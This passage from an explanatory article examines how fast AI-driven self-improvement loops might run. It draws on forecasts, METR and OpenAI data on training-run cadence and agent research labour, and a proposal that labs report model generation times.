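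Others are more cautious about the evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks the change of direction is correct but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam points to OpenAI's records of its own work, in which the length of tasks AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. METR also warns that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

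An observer can't tell from a doubled pace what kind of growth will follow. In the three-loop example, the loop that becomes infinite at 30 months and the one that settles into exponential growth are identical for the first nine rounds, so someone who observed both for two years would see the same acceleration. Ord shows that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, continued in the same pattern, would never make ability infinite in a finite time, even though it looks explosive.

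### Training runs and experiments

The best clue to how the loop will develop would be how long each round takes and how much shorter rounds can become. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's report that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. That means Anthropic finished a new model every month or two.

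The gap between models can be much shorter than a generation, because training runs can overlap. If a run takes four months and the company starts a new one every month, a new model appears every month, but each one started training before its three immediate predecessors were finished. Those predecessors could help with the later stages of its training or with the software around it, but they could not have influenced the decisions the company made before the run began.

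Thinking also takes up only part of a round. Suppose a six-month round has one month of reasoning and planning, followed by five months of training and testing. Doubling the depth of the reasoning lengthens the round by only 17%. Running the models ten times as fast, with something like OpenAI's Ultrafast service, shortens it by only 15%. The trade-off between speed and depth hardly affects the length of the round here, so developers can let their models think for long periods. If training and testing took only a week, the month of reasoning would become the longest part of the round and the trade-off would matter much more.

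Developers can shorten training because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, but they may prefer to use the savings to train a better model. Each training run also has steps that must happen one after another, so adding chips alone can't shorten it below a certain time. Trammell makes a similar argument about parallel research in general.

OpenAI's data from the summer of 2026 show more work being done in parallel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation recorded 3.1 days of work by agents for every eight hours of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computation had also grown, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. The agents rarely did high-level planning, and OpenAI expects that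 computation may limit research more as other obstacles disappear.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic would hit a major obstacle in methods, computation or data in the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

Some loops are already much faster than a training run. An agent can take seconds to rewrite the software that manages its notes and tools, while developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same, so an explosion would still depend on slower ones. He therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. To be useful, these reports would need to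 include when each run started and finished and which earlier models helped design it.
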